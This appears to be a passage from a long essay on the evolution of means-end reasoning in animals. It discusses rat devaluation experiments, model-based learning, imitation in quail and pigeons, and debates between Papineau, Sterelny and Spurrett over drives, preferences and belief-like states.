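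The same essay suggests that timing may explain why these rats needed no lesson and Dickinson's did. The salt water followed the stick within seconds, whereas a rat that pulls a chain must then walk to the tray and open a flap. Circuits that evolved to respond to salt or water may react to an outcome that seems imminent but not to one several steps away. If so, a rat's brain could contain all the information needed to choose the chain and still fail to combine it. This resembles the apple-tree primate's difficulty, and it is a reason to doubt that rats have a general ability to use whatever information they have.

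Rats, mice, monkeys and people have all passed versions of the devaluation test. That list mostly reflects which animals psychologists keep in laboratories, so a species missing from it may not have been tested. The evidence for conditioning is much broader, and Heyes reports that researchers have found it in every major group of animals where they have looked, including flatworms. Passing the devaluation test also depends on how the animal was trained. A rat that responds to devaluation after moderate training may keep pressing after much more training, so a single result isn't enough to establish how even one rat chooses.

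### What would separate the two accounts

Savanah thinks none of this shows that rats reason. One of his objections is that a rat which had concluded "this lever brings a drink that makes me ill" should stop pressing, not press 62 times. But a rat could reach that conclusion and still press, because pressing takes very little effort and an animal can have habits as well as goals. A mixture of the two would produce a reduced rate of pressing.

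His alternative relies on James Gibson's idea of affordances, the things an object offers an animal, such as a surface that can be walked on or a fruit that can be eaten. On this account, the rat detects after its second taste that sucrose offers poisoning, and it needs no concept of poison to do so. This may be right about the sucrose, but it doesn't explain how the second taste affects lever pressing, since the rat never touched the lever during that taste. Something must still connect pressing with sucrose in particular, and Dickinson and Papineau disagree about that connection.

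Savanah proposes a harder test, the Staircase Test. An experimenter trains a rat to push two blocks, one twice as tall as the other, and to climb onto the short one. The rat also learns to climb a ramp to find food on a platform as high as three short blocks. Then the experimenter removes the ramp, puts food on the platform and places the blocks far apart. To reach the food, the rat has to push the tall block under the platform, push the short one against it, and climb them like stairs. Savanah would accept a single success as proof, but predicts that no rat will ever succeed.

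Papineau's chain of dispositions could not easily explain a success. It accounts for the sucrose experiment because the rat already wants the sucrose solution and has often got it by pulling. But nothing in the rat's training makes it want two blocks side by side, or makes that arrangement rewarding. To succeed, the rat would have to see what the arrangement was good for before it had ever built it.

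We would learn much less from a failure. Savanah is looking for conscious reasoning with concepts, which is more than means-end reasoning requires. His test also requires a rat to plan several steps of construction, so a rat that can combine two facts about food might still fail to build stairs.

A smaller change to Dickinson's experiment would bear more directly on the dispute. Suppose that pulling the chain produces only a faint tone, which has never been paired with anything the rat wants. Later, away from the chain, the experimenter repeatedly plays the tone and then gives the rat food. If the rat now pulls the chain when it is hungry, secondary reinforcement can't have strengthened the pulling, because the tone was worthless to the rat when it pulled the chain earlier. Dickinson's account easily explains this result, since the rat has learned that pulling leads to the tone and that the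 tone leads to food.

Papineau could respond that a rat which experiences a pull and a tone together links them in both directions, so that a later desire for the tone brings the pull to mind. But this would change his account substantially. The rat would then be storing what its actions lead to even when it has no use for the results, and could use that information when its needs changed. This ability is a large part of what separates explicit general information from a disposition, whatever format the rat's brain stores the information in.

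### The choice as a calculation

Terms from machine learning help show what the rats must have stored. Suppose that pellets and solution are each worth 10 to a hungry rat. After training, a model-free learner assigns a value of 10 to both the lever and the chain. Making it thirsty doesn't change either value, and neither does giving it a drink in another cage, because the drink doesn't follow either action. During the test both actions go unrewarded, so their values fall together and the learner never favours the chain.

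A model-based learner works out the value of each action at the moment of choice, as the model-based hen did when its wheat went bad:

value of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome in the present state)

Suppose that each action always produced its food in training, and that the rat has since tried both foods while thirsty and found the solution worth 10 and the dry pellets worth 2. Multiplying the probability of each food by its value gives 1 × 10 = 10 for the chain and 1 × 2 = 2 for the lever, so the rat pulls the chain. A rat that hasn't tried the foods while thirsty has only the values it learned while hungry, which give 10 for each action.

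| Thirsty rat | Lever (pellets) | Chain (solution) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with or without the lesson | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Model-based, without the lesson | 10 | 10 | No preference |
| Model-based, with the lesson | 2 | 10 | Chain |

The model-based learner matches both groups of rats if it must learn the worth of an outcome by trying it. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, similarly treat motivation as a mapping from outcomes to their usefulness. They suggest that habits can guide an animal properly only in the motivational states it was in during training. A rat that is always hungry when it meets the chain can therefore rely on habit without doing worse.

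An animal can cope with changing needs in simpler ways than keeping a separate record of outcomes. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues describe a learner that keeps several values for the same thing, such as one for food and one for water, and weights them by its current needs. This may be enough for many animals, but in its simplest form it doesn't reproduce the behaviour of Dickinson's rats. If the learner had recorded the solution's value as water while it was hungry, it would favour the chain as soon as it became thirsty, without first learning about the solution while thirsty. If it recorded that value only when thirsty, a drink in another cage would not raise the chain's value.

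The calculation doesn't settle the dispute between Dickinson and Papineau. Papineau's rat has one link from thirst to the desire for solution and another from that desire to pulling the chain. If the strengths of these links are 10 and 1, multiplying them gives the same 10 as the model-based sum. The calculation does show that the rat must keep track of where an action leads separately from how good the result is. But the rat could do that with a few links between desires and actions, and those wouldn't come close to letting it combine any fact with any other.

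### When planning earns more

Keeping the two lessons separate makes an animal more flexible, but it requires a calculation at every choice, and the flexibility doesn't always bring much benefit. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, measured that benefit in the two-step task, which psychologists widely use to test how far people plan. A model-based learner earned almost nothing extra in this task.

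A person doing the task first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, but about 30% of the time it leads to the other option's second stage. There the person chooses again and either wins or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of which first choice usually leads where, while a model-free learner tends to repeat first choices that ended in a win.

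The knowledge adds few wins. Suppose the best option at one second stage wins 60% of the time and the best option at the other wins 50%. The right first choice then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the time, and the wrong one wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 50% = 53%. Making the first choice by coin toss would win 55% of the time, so even a perfect planner would win only two more times in a hundred.

Kool and colleagues identified five features of the task that held planning back, and changed all of them:

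- The chances of winning were too alike, so choosing well made little difference. They widened the range.
- The chances drifted so slowly that a model-free learner could keep up. They made them change faster.
- The first choice often led to the wrong place. They made it lead to the same place every time.
- Much of the winnings depended on the second choice, which needs no planning. They removed that choice.
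- A single win or loss is poor evidence about the chance of winning. They paid people in varying numbers of points instead.

If the two second stages give rewards of 90 and 20, and each first choice always leads to the same second stage, the right choice earns 70 more than the wrong one. In the earlier example, the gap was four wins in a hundred. The new task also begins from either of two starting points, each with its own pair of options leading to the same two second stages. A planner who finds a high reward from one starting point can use that knowledge immediately from the other, while a model-free learner has to learn it separately from each. Planning therefore helps here for the same reason it helped the rats, because it applies a lesson to an action that wasn't part of that lesson.

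People relied on planning more in the new task than in the old one, and those who planned more earned more. Another weakness of the old task as a measure of planning is that a model-free learner can look like a planner by using the place where it last won as a cue for its first choice.

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017) used both kinds of task to test whether people adjust how much they plan according to how much it benefits them. When the rewards were larger, people planned more in the task where planning improved their results. In the other task, larger rewards made no difference, since a bigger reward is no reason to plan more if planning doesn't improve your chance of getting it.

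## Quail, coconuts and learning a means by watching

Dickinson's rats combined two lessons, but they had learned both first-hand, by pulling the chain and by drinking the solution when thirsty. In his 2001 preprint, Papineau suggested that other animals can use a means only if they or their ancestors have already used it to get something, whereas a human can see that an action leads to something desirable and then do it for the first time.

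### Coconuts in the fire

Papineau illustrates the idea with a story about monkeys at a research station in Puerto Rico. Their trainers sometimes put coconuts in the campfire as a treat. The coconuts burst and the monkeys eat the flesh, but they don't seem to learn that they could put coconuts in the fire themselves. One monkey somehow learned to do this, but the others didn't copy it. Papineau heard the story from the philosopher Ned Block, who heard it from the psychologist Marc Hauser, and he doesn't offer it as evidence.

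A monkey that likes coconut and has often watched others get it may still not try their method, because instrumental conditioning can't teach a behaviour through watching alone. Even if the monkey gets a share of the coconut, that can't strengthen a behaviour it hasn't performed.

Pavlovian conditioning explains a little more, because the monkey can learn that a coconut in the fire is a sign of food. But it will then respond to that sign as it already responds to food, by salivating and coming closer. It does this only after somebody else has put a coconut in the fire, so the conditioning doesn't lead the monkey to put one there itself.

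Papineau and Heyes (2006), in *Rational or associative?*, describe such information as embodied in the wrong place to influence behaviour. The monkey expects food when it sees a coconut in the fire, but this expectation can't combine with its hunger to make it fetch a coconut. The same limitation applies when nobody is acting. If a coconut fell from a tree into a fire and burst, a person who saw it would know how to open the next one, but the monkey would not.

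A better documented coconut-opener is 84J, a rhesus monkey on the island of Cayo Santiago in Puerto Rico. Comins, Russ and colleagues (2011), in *Innovative coconut-opening in a semi free-ranging rhesus monkey (Macaca mulatta)*, report that he chooses the island's cement dock or the rocky ground near it and tosses coconuts underhand. One kind of toss rolls the coconut, and the other sends it into the air so that the shell cracks when it lands. He was the only one of about 1,000 monkeys on the island to do this.

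That seems to support Papineau, since so many monkeys could have learned from 84J and apparently none did. But they may rarely have watched him, or may have tried but lacked the strength or accuracy.

It is also unclear how 84J himself came to do it. Camp and Shupe, who discuss his case, hold that an animal reasons instrumentally when it doesn't value something in itself but brings it about because it represents it as making a difference to whether it reaches its goal. Getting a coconut to the dock would qualify if 84J does it because he understands that hard ground cracks shells. But he might once have cracked a coconut there by accident, and secondary reinforcement could then have made having a coconut on the dock attractive in itself. Camp and Shupe accept that trial and error could produce the same behaviour.

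### Copying without learning what an action is for

Animals pick up habits from each other. In the 1940s, the habit of pecking through milk-bottle tops to reach the cream spread quickly among British blue tits. But Papineau points out that a novice may follow an expert to the bottles and then learn by ordinary trial and error. An animal can also learn from others where things are. If it sees another roll over a log and find grubs, it learns that there are grubs under logs, and it may already know how to move a log.

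Zentall gives an even simpler example in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals*. Ducks in a pen may ignore a hole big enough to escape through unless they are near another duck as it leaves. The escaping duck may only have drawn their attention to the hole, and a ball rolling through it might have worked as well.

Some animals copy movements, but they can do so without learning what the movements achieve. Papineau calls this mimicry and contrasts it with "true imitation", in which the animal learns by watching that an action is connected with an outcome. His hypothesis therefore predicts that if other animals copy what they see, they will do so whether or not it brings the demonstrator a reward.

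### The quail experiments

Akins and Zentall (1998), in *Imitation in Japanese quail*, tested this with a small metal plate that a quail could press by pecking it or stepping on it. They trained two quail to demonstrate pecking and two to demonstrate stepping. A fifth quail ate from the feeder now and then without touching the plate. Each of 32 untrained males watched for five minutes and then had ten minutes with the plate. Some saw a demonstrator get food for each response, while others saw one respond just as often without getting food.

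Whether a bird watches pecking or stepping, it sees the plate move, so if watching merely drew its attention to the plate, it would have no reason to prefer one action to the other. The experimenters left out five birds that had barely responded, and the rest divided their responses as follows.

| Demonstrator's action | Food for the demonstrator | Observers | Pecks as a share of observers' responses |
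|---|---|---|---|
| Pecking | Yes | 5 | 84% |
| Stepping | Yes | 6 | 16% |
| Pecking | No | 5 | 59% |
| Stepping | No | 5 | 46% |
| Neither | Yes | 6 | 30% |

When the demonstrator got food, the observers mostly used the same action. When it got nothing, the two groups differed by only 13 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results are evidence that reward increases copying, but with about five birds in each group, they are weaker evidence that quail never copy without it.

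A second experiment varied the observers' hunger. In *Imitative learning in Japanese quail (Coturnix japonica) depends on the motivational state*, Dorrance and Zentall (2001) fed two groups of quail before they watched a demonstrator and kept two groups hungry. They tested one group of each kind immediately and the other after a 30-minute delay. Only the hungry birds copied the demonstrator, and they did so at both times. Their copying after the delay shows that they had stored something, because the demonstrator was no longer there to prompt them.

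According to Papineau, the birds had to be hungry while they watched, and being hungry at the test didn't make up for having been full earlier. If so, quail differ from Dickinson's rats, which can learn while hungry what the chain delivers and use this later when thirsty. A full quail that sees pecking produce food apparently doesn't keep this information for when it is next hungry. This conclusion depends on the fed birds having been hungry again by the time of the test, since a full bird has little reason to work for food whatever it has learned.

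### Why reward and hunger might matter

Papineau considers three explanations. The first combines mimicry with a kind of empathy. A quail sees another pecking and feels an urge to peck. If the watching quail is hungry, seeing the other bird eat gives it a faint version of the satisfaction of eating. This feeling works as a reward and strengthens the urge. A full quail gets no such feeling, so it doesn't act on its urge to peck.

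Pigeons sometimes peck or step along while they watch a demonstrator. Conditioning normally strengthens something the animal has done, so in these cases it may have actual behaviour to strengthen, not just an urge.

The second explanation is that hunger and food affect whether the observer watches closely. A hungry bird may be interested in food and so notice what the bird getting it is doing, while a full bird may not look. The observer might then copy what it sees without learning anything about the result.

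Heyes suggested the third, which relies on secondary reinforcement. Quail are social and often see others eating while they eat. The sight of another quail feeding could therefore become rewarding, much as the rustle of paper could for the chimpanzees that unwrapped banana. If an observer feels an urge to peck and then sees the demonstrator feed, the sight rewards the urge. Hunger matters because the sight became rewarding by preceding relief from hunger.

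Akins and Zentall's quail had lived in groups for their first four or five weeks, so they could have learned this. An experimenter could test Heyes's explanation against empathy by raising quail that never see another bird feed. If these quail still copied rewarded demonstrators more than unrewarded ones, secondary reinforcement couldn't be the reason.

All three explanations assume that a quail can match what it sees another bird do with what it can do itself, which is not trivial. McGregor, Saggerson and colleagues (2006), in *Blind imitation in pigeons, Columba livia*, point out that a bird watching another bird step sees its whole body rise and its foot land. When the observer steps, it doesn't usually look at its feet, and mostly sees the same surroundings from a little higher up. One theory is that birds learn to match what they see with what they do by doing things at the same time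 as their companions.

### Rational or associative?

The quail's behaviour is easy to describe as reasoning. The quail sees that the demonstrator's pecking produced food, infers that its own pecking will too, and wants food, so it decides to peck. To test this account against Heyes's explanation, Papineau and Heyes propose an outcome devaluation test like those that rats have passed, except that the quail would learn by watching. Hungry quail would see pecking produce one food and stepping produce a different-looking but equally tasty food. They would then eat their fill of one of the foods before being given access to the plate.

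If the birds avoided the action that had produced that food, they must have learned more from watching than an urge to peck or step when they saw the plate.

Papineau and Heyes argue that this result would not prove that quail are rational. The birds might have associated each action with its food, and losing their appetite for one food could then suppress the action linked to it. They think that calling an animal "rational" or "associative" explains little, and that researchers should ask which mechanism the animal has and which inferences that mechanism allows.

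They are right about the labels, but their test would still help show whether quail have a record of what each action leads to, which is part of what means-end reasoning requires.

In *Imitative learning of stimulus-response and response-outcome associations in pigeons*, Saggerson, George and Honey (2005) had pigeons watch a demonstrator get food under a red light for one of two actions and under a green light for the other. They then made one outcome less attractive, for example by giving the observers food with the red light on and repeatedly showing them the green light without food. When the observers were later given the plate with neither light on, they were less likely to use the action that had led to that outcome.

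McGregor and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this than knowledge of outcomes. Suppose a pigeon had only linked red with pecking and green with stepping. When it later saw the green light and got no food, any urge to step would have weakened. When it saw the red light, food would have rewarded any urge to peck. It would then favour pecking without knowing what either action produced. Papineau and Heyes proposed feeding the birds until they were tired of one food, which would avoid this problem if the experimenters did it well away from any cue the birds could have linked to an action.

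McGregor and colleagues then found that pigeons copy a demonstrator even when its actions earn no food. They first trained 16 pigeons to peck and to step for food. Each pigeon then watched a demonstrator either peck or step about 180 times in ten minutes without being fed. In a test where the observers weren't fed either, those that had watched pecking pecked for 56% of their responses, compared with 26% for those that had watched stepping.

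In a second experiment, each pigeon twice watched a demonstrator respond 150 times. The demonstrator got food about 79 times on one occasion and about three times on the other.

| Food for the demonstrator | Pecks after watching pecking | Pecks after watching stepping |
|---|---|---|
| About 79 times | 62% | 38% |
| About 3 times | 54% | 32% |

The pigeons copied about equally in both cases. They had noticed the food, since they responded more often overall after seeing the demonstrator eat a lot. So seeing the food made them more active but no more likely to choose the action that had produced it.

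These results are compatible with the quail experiments. The pigeons were a different species and already knew from experience that both actions could produce food, so they had little to learn from a demonstrator's success. But the results do show that a bird can copy another's choice of action regardless of the outcome. Young children may do the same, since McGregor and colleagues note that children who are imitating typically begin to take outcomes into account at about age three.

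### What Papineau gave up and what he kept

In *Human Minds*, Papineau accepts the quail as a clear counterexample and drops the claim that only humans truly imitate. He may have conceded more than he had to. He describes true imitation both as learning that an action is connected with an outcome and as copying an action just when one has seen it lead to something one wants. The quail meet the second description, but they may not meet the first if the attention explanation is correct and the food only made them watch more closely.

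Papineau acknowledges part of this. He says the quail's ability may turn out to be a quirk, such as secondary reinforcement by the sight of others eating. A more powerful kind of imitation might then still be unique to humans. But he says quail and humans could also share the same mechanism of empathy, and he leaves the question to experimenters.

He still thinks that learning by observation was a crucial step in the evolution of means-end reasoning, because ordinary conditioning deals only with actions the animal has performed and results it has experienced. An animal that can learn from what it sees has much more information about means and ends, including things that have happened only to others.

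If Heyes's explanation is correct, though, this step may have been smaller than Papineau supposes. Mimicry, group living and ordinary secondary reinforcement would together be enough to make a quail copy successful behaviour, so nothing new would have had to evolve specifically for learning about outcomes.

Learning by observation also differs from combining what one has learned. On Papineau's empathy account, the quail ends up with a disposition to peck when it wants food, which is embodied information just as it would be if the quail had learned by pecking. A quail could be an excellent imitator and still be unable to combine two facts it had observed. A rat might combine what it learned from its own experience well but learn nothing from watching other rats. Means-end reasoning requires the ability to combine information, and learning by observation provides more information to combine.

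Papineau argues that animals had to be able to imitate what they saw before they could learn new means by picturing an action and its result. He takes imagining to be a faint version of seeing. If seeing somebody open a coconut in a fire doesn't lead a monkey to do the same, then imagining another monkey doing it shouldn't either.

That argument is convincing only if imagination works like watching somebody else. An animal might instead imagine performing the action, by partly activating the systems that control its own movements. It would then be rehearsing something it could do, without first having to translate another animal's movements into its own.

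### When watching is worth it

Suppose a bird finds five kinds of berry, of which one is safe and the other four each cause a day's illness. If it tries them in random order, it will be ill for two days on average before finding the safe kind. A bird that watches an experienced companion and eats the same kind avoids this illness.

This advantage depends on the situation. Zentall notes that learning from others should be less valuable when learning for oneself takes little effort or risk, when the animal's present behaviour already works, or when outcomes are certain. It should be more valuable when the animal being watched is successful. The observer must also be able to recognise success. If the berries cause illness only overnight, a bird that watches another eat them will see no ill effects and wrongly learn that they are safe. Even a correct lesson may be out of date if a different berry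 is safe next season.

McGregor and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that copying raises the average fitness of a population only if animals copy mainly when others are likely to know better. Possible rules include copying successful individuals, copying the majority, and copying when uncertain. The pigeons didn't follow the first rule, since they copied the demonstrator that got food 3 times and the one that got it 79 times equally readily.

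For some problems, watching others can replace means-end reasoning. When mistakes are harmful but a companion has already found the answer, an animal can get most of the benefit by copying, without understanding why the action works. Reasoning offers more when the animal's needs differ from those of the companions it watches, or when none of them has solved the problem, as was the case for the monkey 84J on Cayo Santiago.

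## Sterelny and Papineau on how drives became preferences

The rat and quail experiments examined how animals learn the consequences of actions. Means-end reasoning also requires goals, and the animals in those experiments wanted little besides food and drink. People want things for which they have no basic drive, such as a new roof. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny asks how such motivations could have evolved. He calls them preferences, meaning that they represent wanted states of the outside world and that an animal can learn them and rank them against each other.

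Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, points out that beliefs could have evolved without preferences, though writers on the evolution of mind had tended to assume that the two evolved together. An animal could represent its surroundings in detail and still act on a simple hierarchy of drives, so explaining why beliefs evolved doesn't explain why preferences did. He develops some explanations for preferences but calls them speculative and thinks they are probably wrong.

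### Why drives are usually enough

Sterelny treats the two separately because, he argues, an animal's body is a more reliable source of information than its surroundings. Other organisms often benefit from deceiving an animal, as predators do when they copy the flashes of a firefly's mates, so selection can favour animals that check several cues before they act. The parts of a single body have no such conflict, because they survive and reproduce together. Selection should therefore make the signals of hunger or thirst clear and reliable.

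If signals such as thirst are reliable, an animal can act on them directly. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, reports that Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by having preferences about drinks when it could just feel thirsty. If the animal is both thirsty and frightened, a built-in ranking of its drives can determine which one controls its behaviour.

Some goals are too complicated for drives. *Drives and Preferences* (2005) gives Sterelny's example of social status among primates. A monkey might rise in its group by winning a fight, grooming a powerful ally or staying close to its mother. These situations have no sight, sound or feeling in common that a drive could respond to, so the monkey has to keep track of how members of its group relate to each other. Sterelny also expects preferences to help when an animal has many possible actions to choose from, or when its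 needs change in ways its ancestors never experienced.

These conditions suggest a late date, though readers disagree about how late Sterelny meant. In his reading notes in *Important Sources*, Spurrett (2013) took Sterelny to be sure that the change had happened in primates and undecided about rats. Two years later, Spurrett wrote that Sterelny definitely included hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) and perhaps some other species. Sterelny doesn't think the change is complete even in humans, and he attributes much of their behaviour to quick and simple procedures.

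In *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne describes another argument from the book that fits a late date. Human culture changes much faster than genes, so selection favoured minds that could adjust to many ways of life. A fixed set of drives would suit such a species badly, since what was worth wanting would keep changing.

### Four marks of a preference

Sterelny gives four ways preferences improve on drives. Preferences free motivation from immediate reward and can aim at changes in the outside world, and animals can learn new ones and rank them. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, admires Sterelny's book but argues that none of the four clearly distinguishes preferences from drives.

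Drinking makes a thirsty animal feel better immediately. Rereading *Middlemarch* satisfies no bodily need, so wanting to reread it looks like a different kind of motivation. Papineau replies that nobody would reread it if neither the book nor the thought of it gave them pleasure. He cites a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, known as Elliott, who had lost his emotional reactions to real and imagined events. Elliott could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without deciding.

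Elliott's case suggests that human decisions depend on feeling, but a pleasant feeling about an outcome can come long before the outcome itself. Someone who plants a walnut tree may enjoy the thought of the walnuts today and wait years to eat one. Preferences may therefore let an animal act without needing the reward soon, even if its decisions still depend on feeling. This claim is weaker than Sterelny's, and it doesn't sharply separate preferences from drives, because secondary reinforcement can also keep an animal working through several steps before a meal.

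Sterelny's claim about the outside world is less convincing. He describes drives as part of the system that keeps the body's internal state in balance, but Papineau points out that the male sex drive exists to fertilise eggs, not to lower hormone levels. Hormones may switch the drive on and off, but its goal lies outside the body. In temperature regulation, by contrast, the temperature that switches the system off may also be the one it exists to reach.

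Sterelny could answer that an animal with a preference must be able to recognise the state it wants, as a monkey pursuing status must recognise a useful alliance. But an animal could gain that ability and still have the same kind of motivation as before.

Papineau agrees that learning new wants was a crucial step in evolution, but he thinks many birds and mammals can do it. A reader's comment on *Drives and Preferences* describes bears in California's national parks. When campers began to hang their food from trees, the bears stopped raiding campsites and started looking for ropes. The reader suggests this may be planning without representing a goal. Secondary reinforcement could explain part of the behaviour, because a bear that often finds food soon after finding a rope will learn to want to find ropes. An animal can learn to want anything it can recognise in this way.

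The ability to learn new wants is an advance, but it is too common to mark a change that happened only in primates. Sterelny could also have pointed out that secondary reinforcement leads an animal to want only things that have already preceded a reward in its own experience. People, by contrast, wanted a polio vaccine before anyone had benefited from one, because they could work out what it would do. Wants like that would be a better sign of a new kind of mind, but they depend on means-end reasoning, so they can't explain how it began.

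The remaining mark is the ability to rank wants. Sterelny notes that chimpanzees sometimes suppress their cries while mating, which suggests that they want to avoid detection as well as to mate. Sparrows call others to join them at a risky feeding site, so they seem to be influenced by both hunger and fear. Sterelny thinks a creature with only drives couldn't respond to two motives at once, because its strongest drive would completely control its behavior.

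Papineau sees no reason why simple animals should be so limited. If an animal can eat and watch for predators at the same time, hunger and fear can both affect what it does. When the two drives would lead to incompatible behaviour, he says, one has to override the other.

He is right that an animal often has to choose one action, but that doesn't mean a single drive has to determine the choice. Suppose a sparrow can feed in only one of three places, and we score the food and the danger in each on the same scale.

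| Feeding place | Food | Danger | Food minus danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Hedge | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Nest hole | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If hunger alone controls the sparrow, it goes to the open field, and if fear alone does, it stays in the nest hole. Only a sparrow that weighs food against danger chooses the hedge, which is the best place overall. Ranking options by total value is therefore better than letting the strongest drive win, even when the sparrow can do only one thing.

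But this advantage doesn't support a late date either. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) cites experiments by Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover in which rats chose between electrical stimulation of the brain and a sugar solution. The rats traded the two off against each other, even when one option combined both. Ranking also doesn't require an animal to represent a goal, because the sparrow needs only a value for each place.

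Papineau concludes that humans differ from other animals in degree. We can learn to want more things because we can represent more things, not because we have a special kind of motivation.

### What makes a state belief-like

Papineau and Sterelny also disagree about when an animal's information becomes belief-like. Both contrast beliefs with states like a frog's detection of a fly, which can only make the frog turn and snap. Sterelny calls a state a decoupled representation if it tracks something in the world but doesn't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

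His test is whether the state can lead to many responses. When a vervet monkey sees a martial eagle, a large bird that preys on monkeys, it may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. The monkey's recognition of the eagle therefore doesn't seem to be tied to any one response.

Sterelny acknowledges in a footnote a problem that Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith raised with this test. The monkey may have three separate states, for an eagle far away, at a middle distance and about to strike, each of which always produces its own single response. Sterelny answers that the monkey's representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers a test that avoids the problem.

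He asks whether the same state leads to different responses when the animal has different motivations. An animal that recognises a fruit tree may sit in its shade when hot and climb it for food when hungry. We may suppose that the animal perceives the tree the same way both times, so its response differs because it wants something different.

Varied goals are therefore essential to Papineau's test. If an animal wanted only food, its recognition of the tree would serve only that purpose, however finely it distinguished near trees from far ones or ripe fruit from unripe. Once it also wants shade, it can use the same information for two ends. On this view, a belief-like state carries information about the animal's circumstances, and its effect on behavior depends on which motivation is active.

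An animal might still seem to pass this test without really passing it. It might head for a tree's shade because it sees a shadow, and climb the tree because it sees fruit, without having any single state that represents the tree. Frogs seem to work rather like this. They use different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can affect one of these abilities but not the others.

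An injury could provide similar evidence about the animal under the tree. If the animal could no longer find either shade or fruit, but could still see shadows and coloured objects, the two behaviours would probably depend on one representation. If it lost only one ability, the behaviours would probably have separate sources.

By this test, conditioning can produce belief-like states if the animal learns more than a habit. A rat that presses a lever out of habit when a bell rings will press whether or not it is hungry. But a rat that has learned what each action brings can respond to the same bell by pressing the lever for food when it is hungry and pulling a chain for a drink when it is thirsty, so its perception of the bell is belief-like.

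This is a problem for Sterelny, who suggests that decoupled representations may have first appeared when great apes began to track each other's mental states. He explains Dickinson's rats by saying that they have many specific drives and that what they have learned to do depends on which drive is active. Papineau accepts that explanation, but points out that it means the rats have belief-like states by his test.

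By the same test, however, belief-like states require very little reasoning. The animal under the tree could manage with two rules, one for when it is hot and one for when it is hungry. It could have inherited both or learned them from experience, as the apple-tree primate did.

### Why causal knowledge may stay locked in

Papineau thinks the more important difference is between information about the present scene and general causal information. When an animal sees a tree, its visual system changes for a while, and this temporary change can influence several behaviours. Embodied causal information cannot influence several behaviours in this way.

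Rats can have this limitation and still be quite discriminating about causes. In experiments by Dickinson, rats stopped pressing a lever for food if food arrived just as often when they didn't press. But the rats did learn to press if a brief flash came before each delivery that didn't depend on pressing. They behaved as if the flash accounted for that food and pressing accounted for the rest.

Sterelny denies that this knowledge is decoupled, since the rats have used it only to press levers. Papineau agrees but looks for a deeper explanation. He thinks the rat's information is probably embodied in its inclination to press the lever when hungry, in which case giving the rat more opportunities to use the information wouldn't decouple it.

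We can't tell from these experiments whether Papineau is right. A rat with only a lever can show what it knows only by pressing, so explicit knowledge would produce the same results. He presents it as his opinion that most animals store causal information in dispositions, and he isn't sure how far this applies outside our species. He mentions that other primates are strikingly bad at understanding simple causal mechanisms, which his view would help to explain.

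If he is right, varied goals can't be the only condition that favours means-end reasoning. They make it useful for an animal to have one representation of a tree that serves several purposes. But as long as the same few actions keep serving those purposes, a separate disposition for each is enough. Explicit causal information becomes useful only when the animal also has novel options.

### Complex bodies and competing needs

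Spurrett challenges Sterelny's assumption that an animal's body gives it clear signals about its needs. Even without deception, those needs may be hard to track. Artificial sweeteners, for example, activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. Temperature is detected by several kinds of receptor spread unevenly over the skin. On a human nose, receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost none for cold. The brain has to combine such signals before they can guide behaviour, and some arrive late.

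Some conflict also occurs inside the body. Genes in one individual don't always have the same interests, and a large animal hosts many other organisms, some of which may benefit from manipulating it.

Even perfectly accurate signals wouldn't solve the problem, because an animal can respond to the same need in different ways. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink or eat, since nearly all food contains water. Each option uses energy and time, and some put the animal at risk of being eaten, which is far worse than being slightly hungry every day.

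A fixed ranking of drives handles such choices quickly but misses opportunities. If safety always comes before food, an animal will give up a large meal to avoid a tiny risk. Spurrett thinks selection can therefore favour an animal that attaches a value to each available action and updates these values as its needs and surroundings change. He calls these values preferences, but he means something more modest than Sterelny does, since they need not be conscious or represent a goal.

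The animal's own body adds to the problem. To reach for something, an animal has to contract some muscles while relaxing others that would pull the limb the wrong way. It can't use the same limb for two incompatible movements at once, so the signals for competing actions have to converge somewhere in its nervous system. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called such a point a final common path.

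Spurrett suggests that this is a natural place for values to influence behaviour. He cites experiments by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher in which monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and received juice. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in the nerve cells that control eye movements already varied with how much juice each movement was likely to bring. The monkeys' brains didn't need a separate map of the world to rank the two movements, because the ranking was present in the circuits that produced the movements.

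Spurrett therefore adds competition between actions for the same parts of the body to his usual conditions about costs and cues. He also expects real animals to use such values for only some choices. An omnivore, for example, might rank its foods in fine detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes a certain level.

This explains how animals could choose well among actions they already have, but it doesn't explain how they could work out a new one. Spurrett accepts this. He regards means-end reasoning mainly as an ability to simulate the results of actions, and thinks an animal could evaluate simulated results with the same values it uses for real ones.

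Wayne Christensen also doubts that a loose collection of simple control systems is enough. In *The evolutionary origins of volition* (Christensen, 2007), he notes that forming a goal should involve combining information about the available actions, and that acting on the goal should involve the same processes controlling movement. Sterelny's built-in hierarchy has no obvious place for this. Sterelny cites with approval the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that intelligent behaviour could come from layers of simple responses in which one layer overrides another.

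Christensen's later critique, published in 2010, concerns belief-like states. In the preprint of *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, Christensen (2009) argues that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it is found throughout multicellular animals, and that the definition fails to capture what is distinctive about belief. Walmsley (2022) takes this to mean that Sterelny's most complex control system evolved as early as the nervous system. He defends Sterelny's account overall, but concedes that it gives few details of how simple control developed into complex control.

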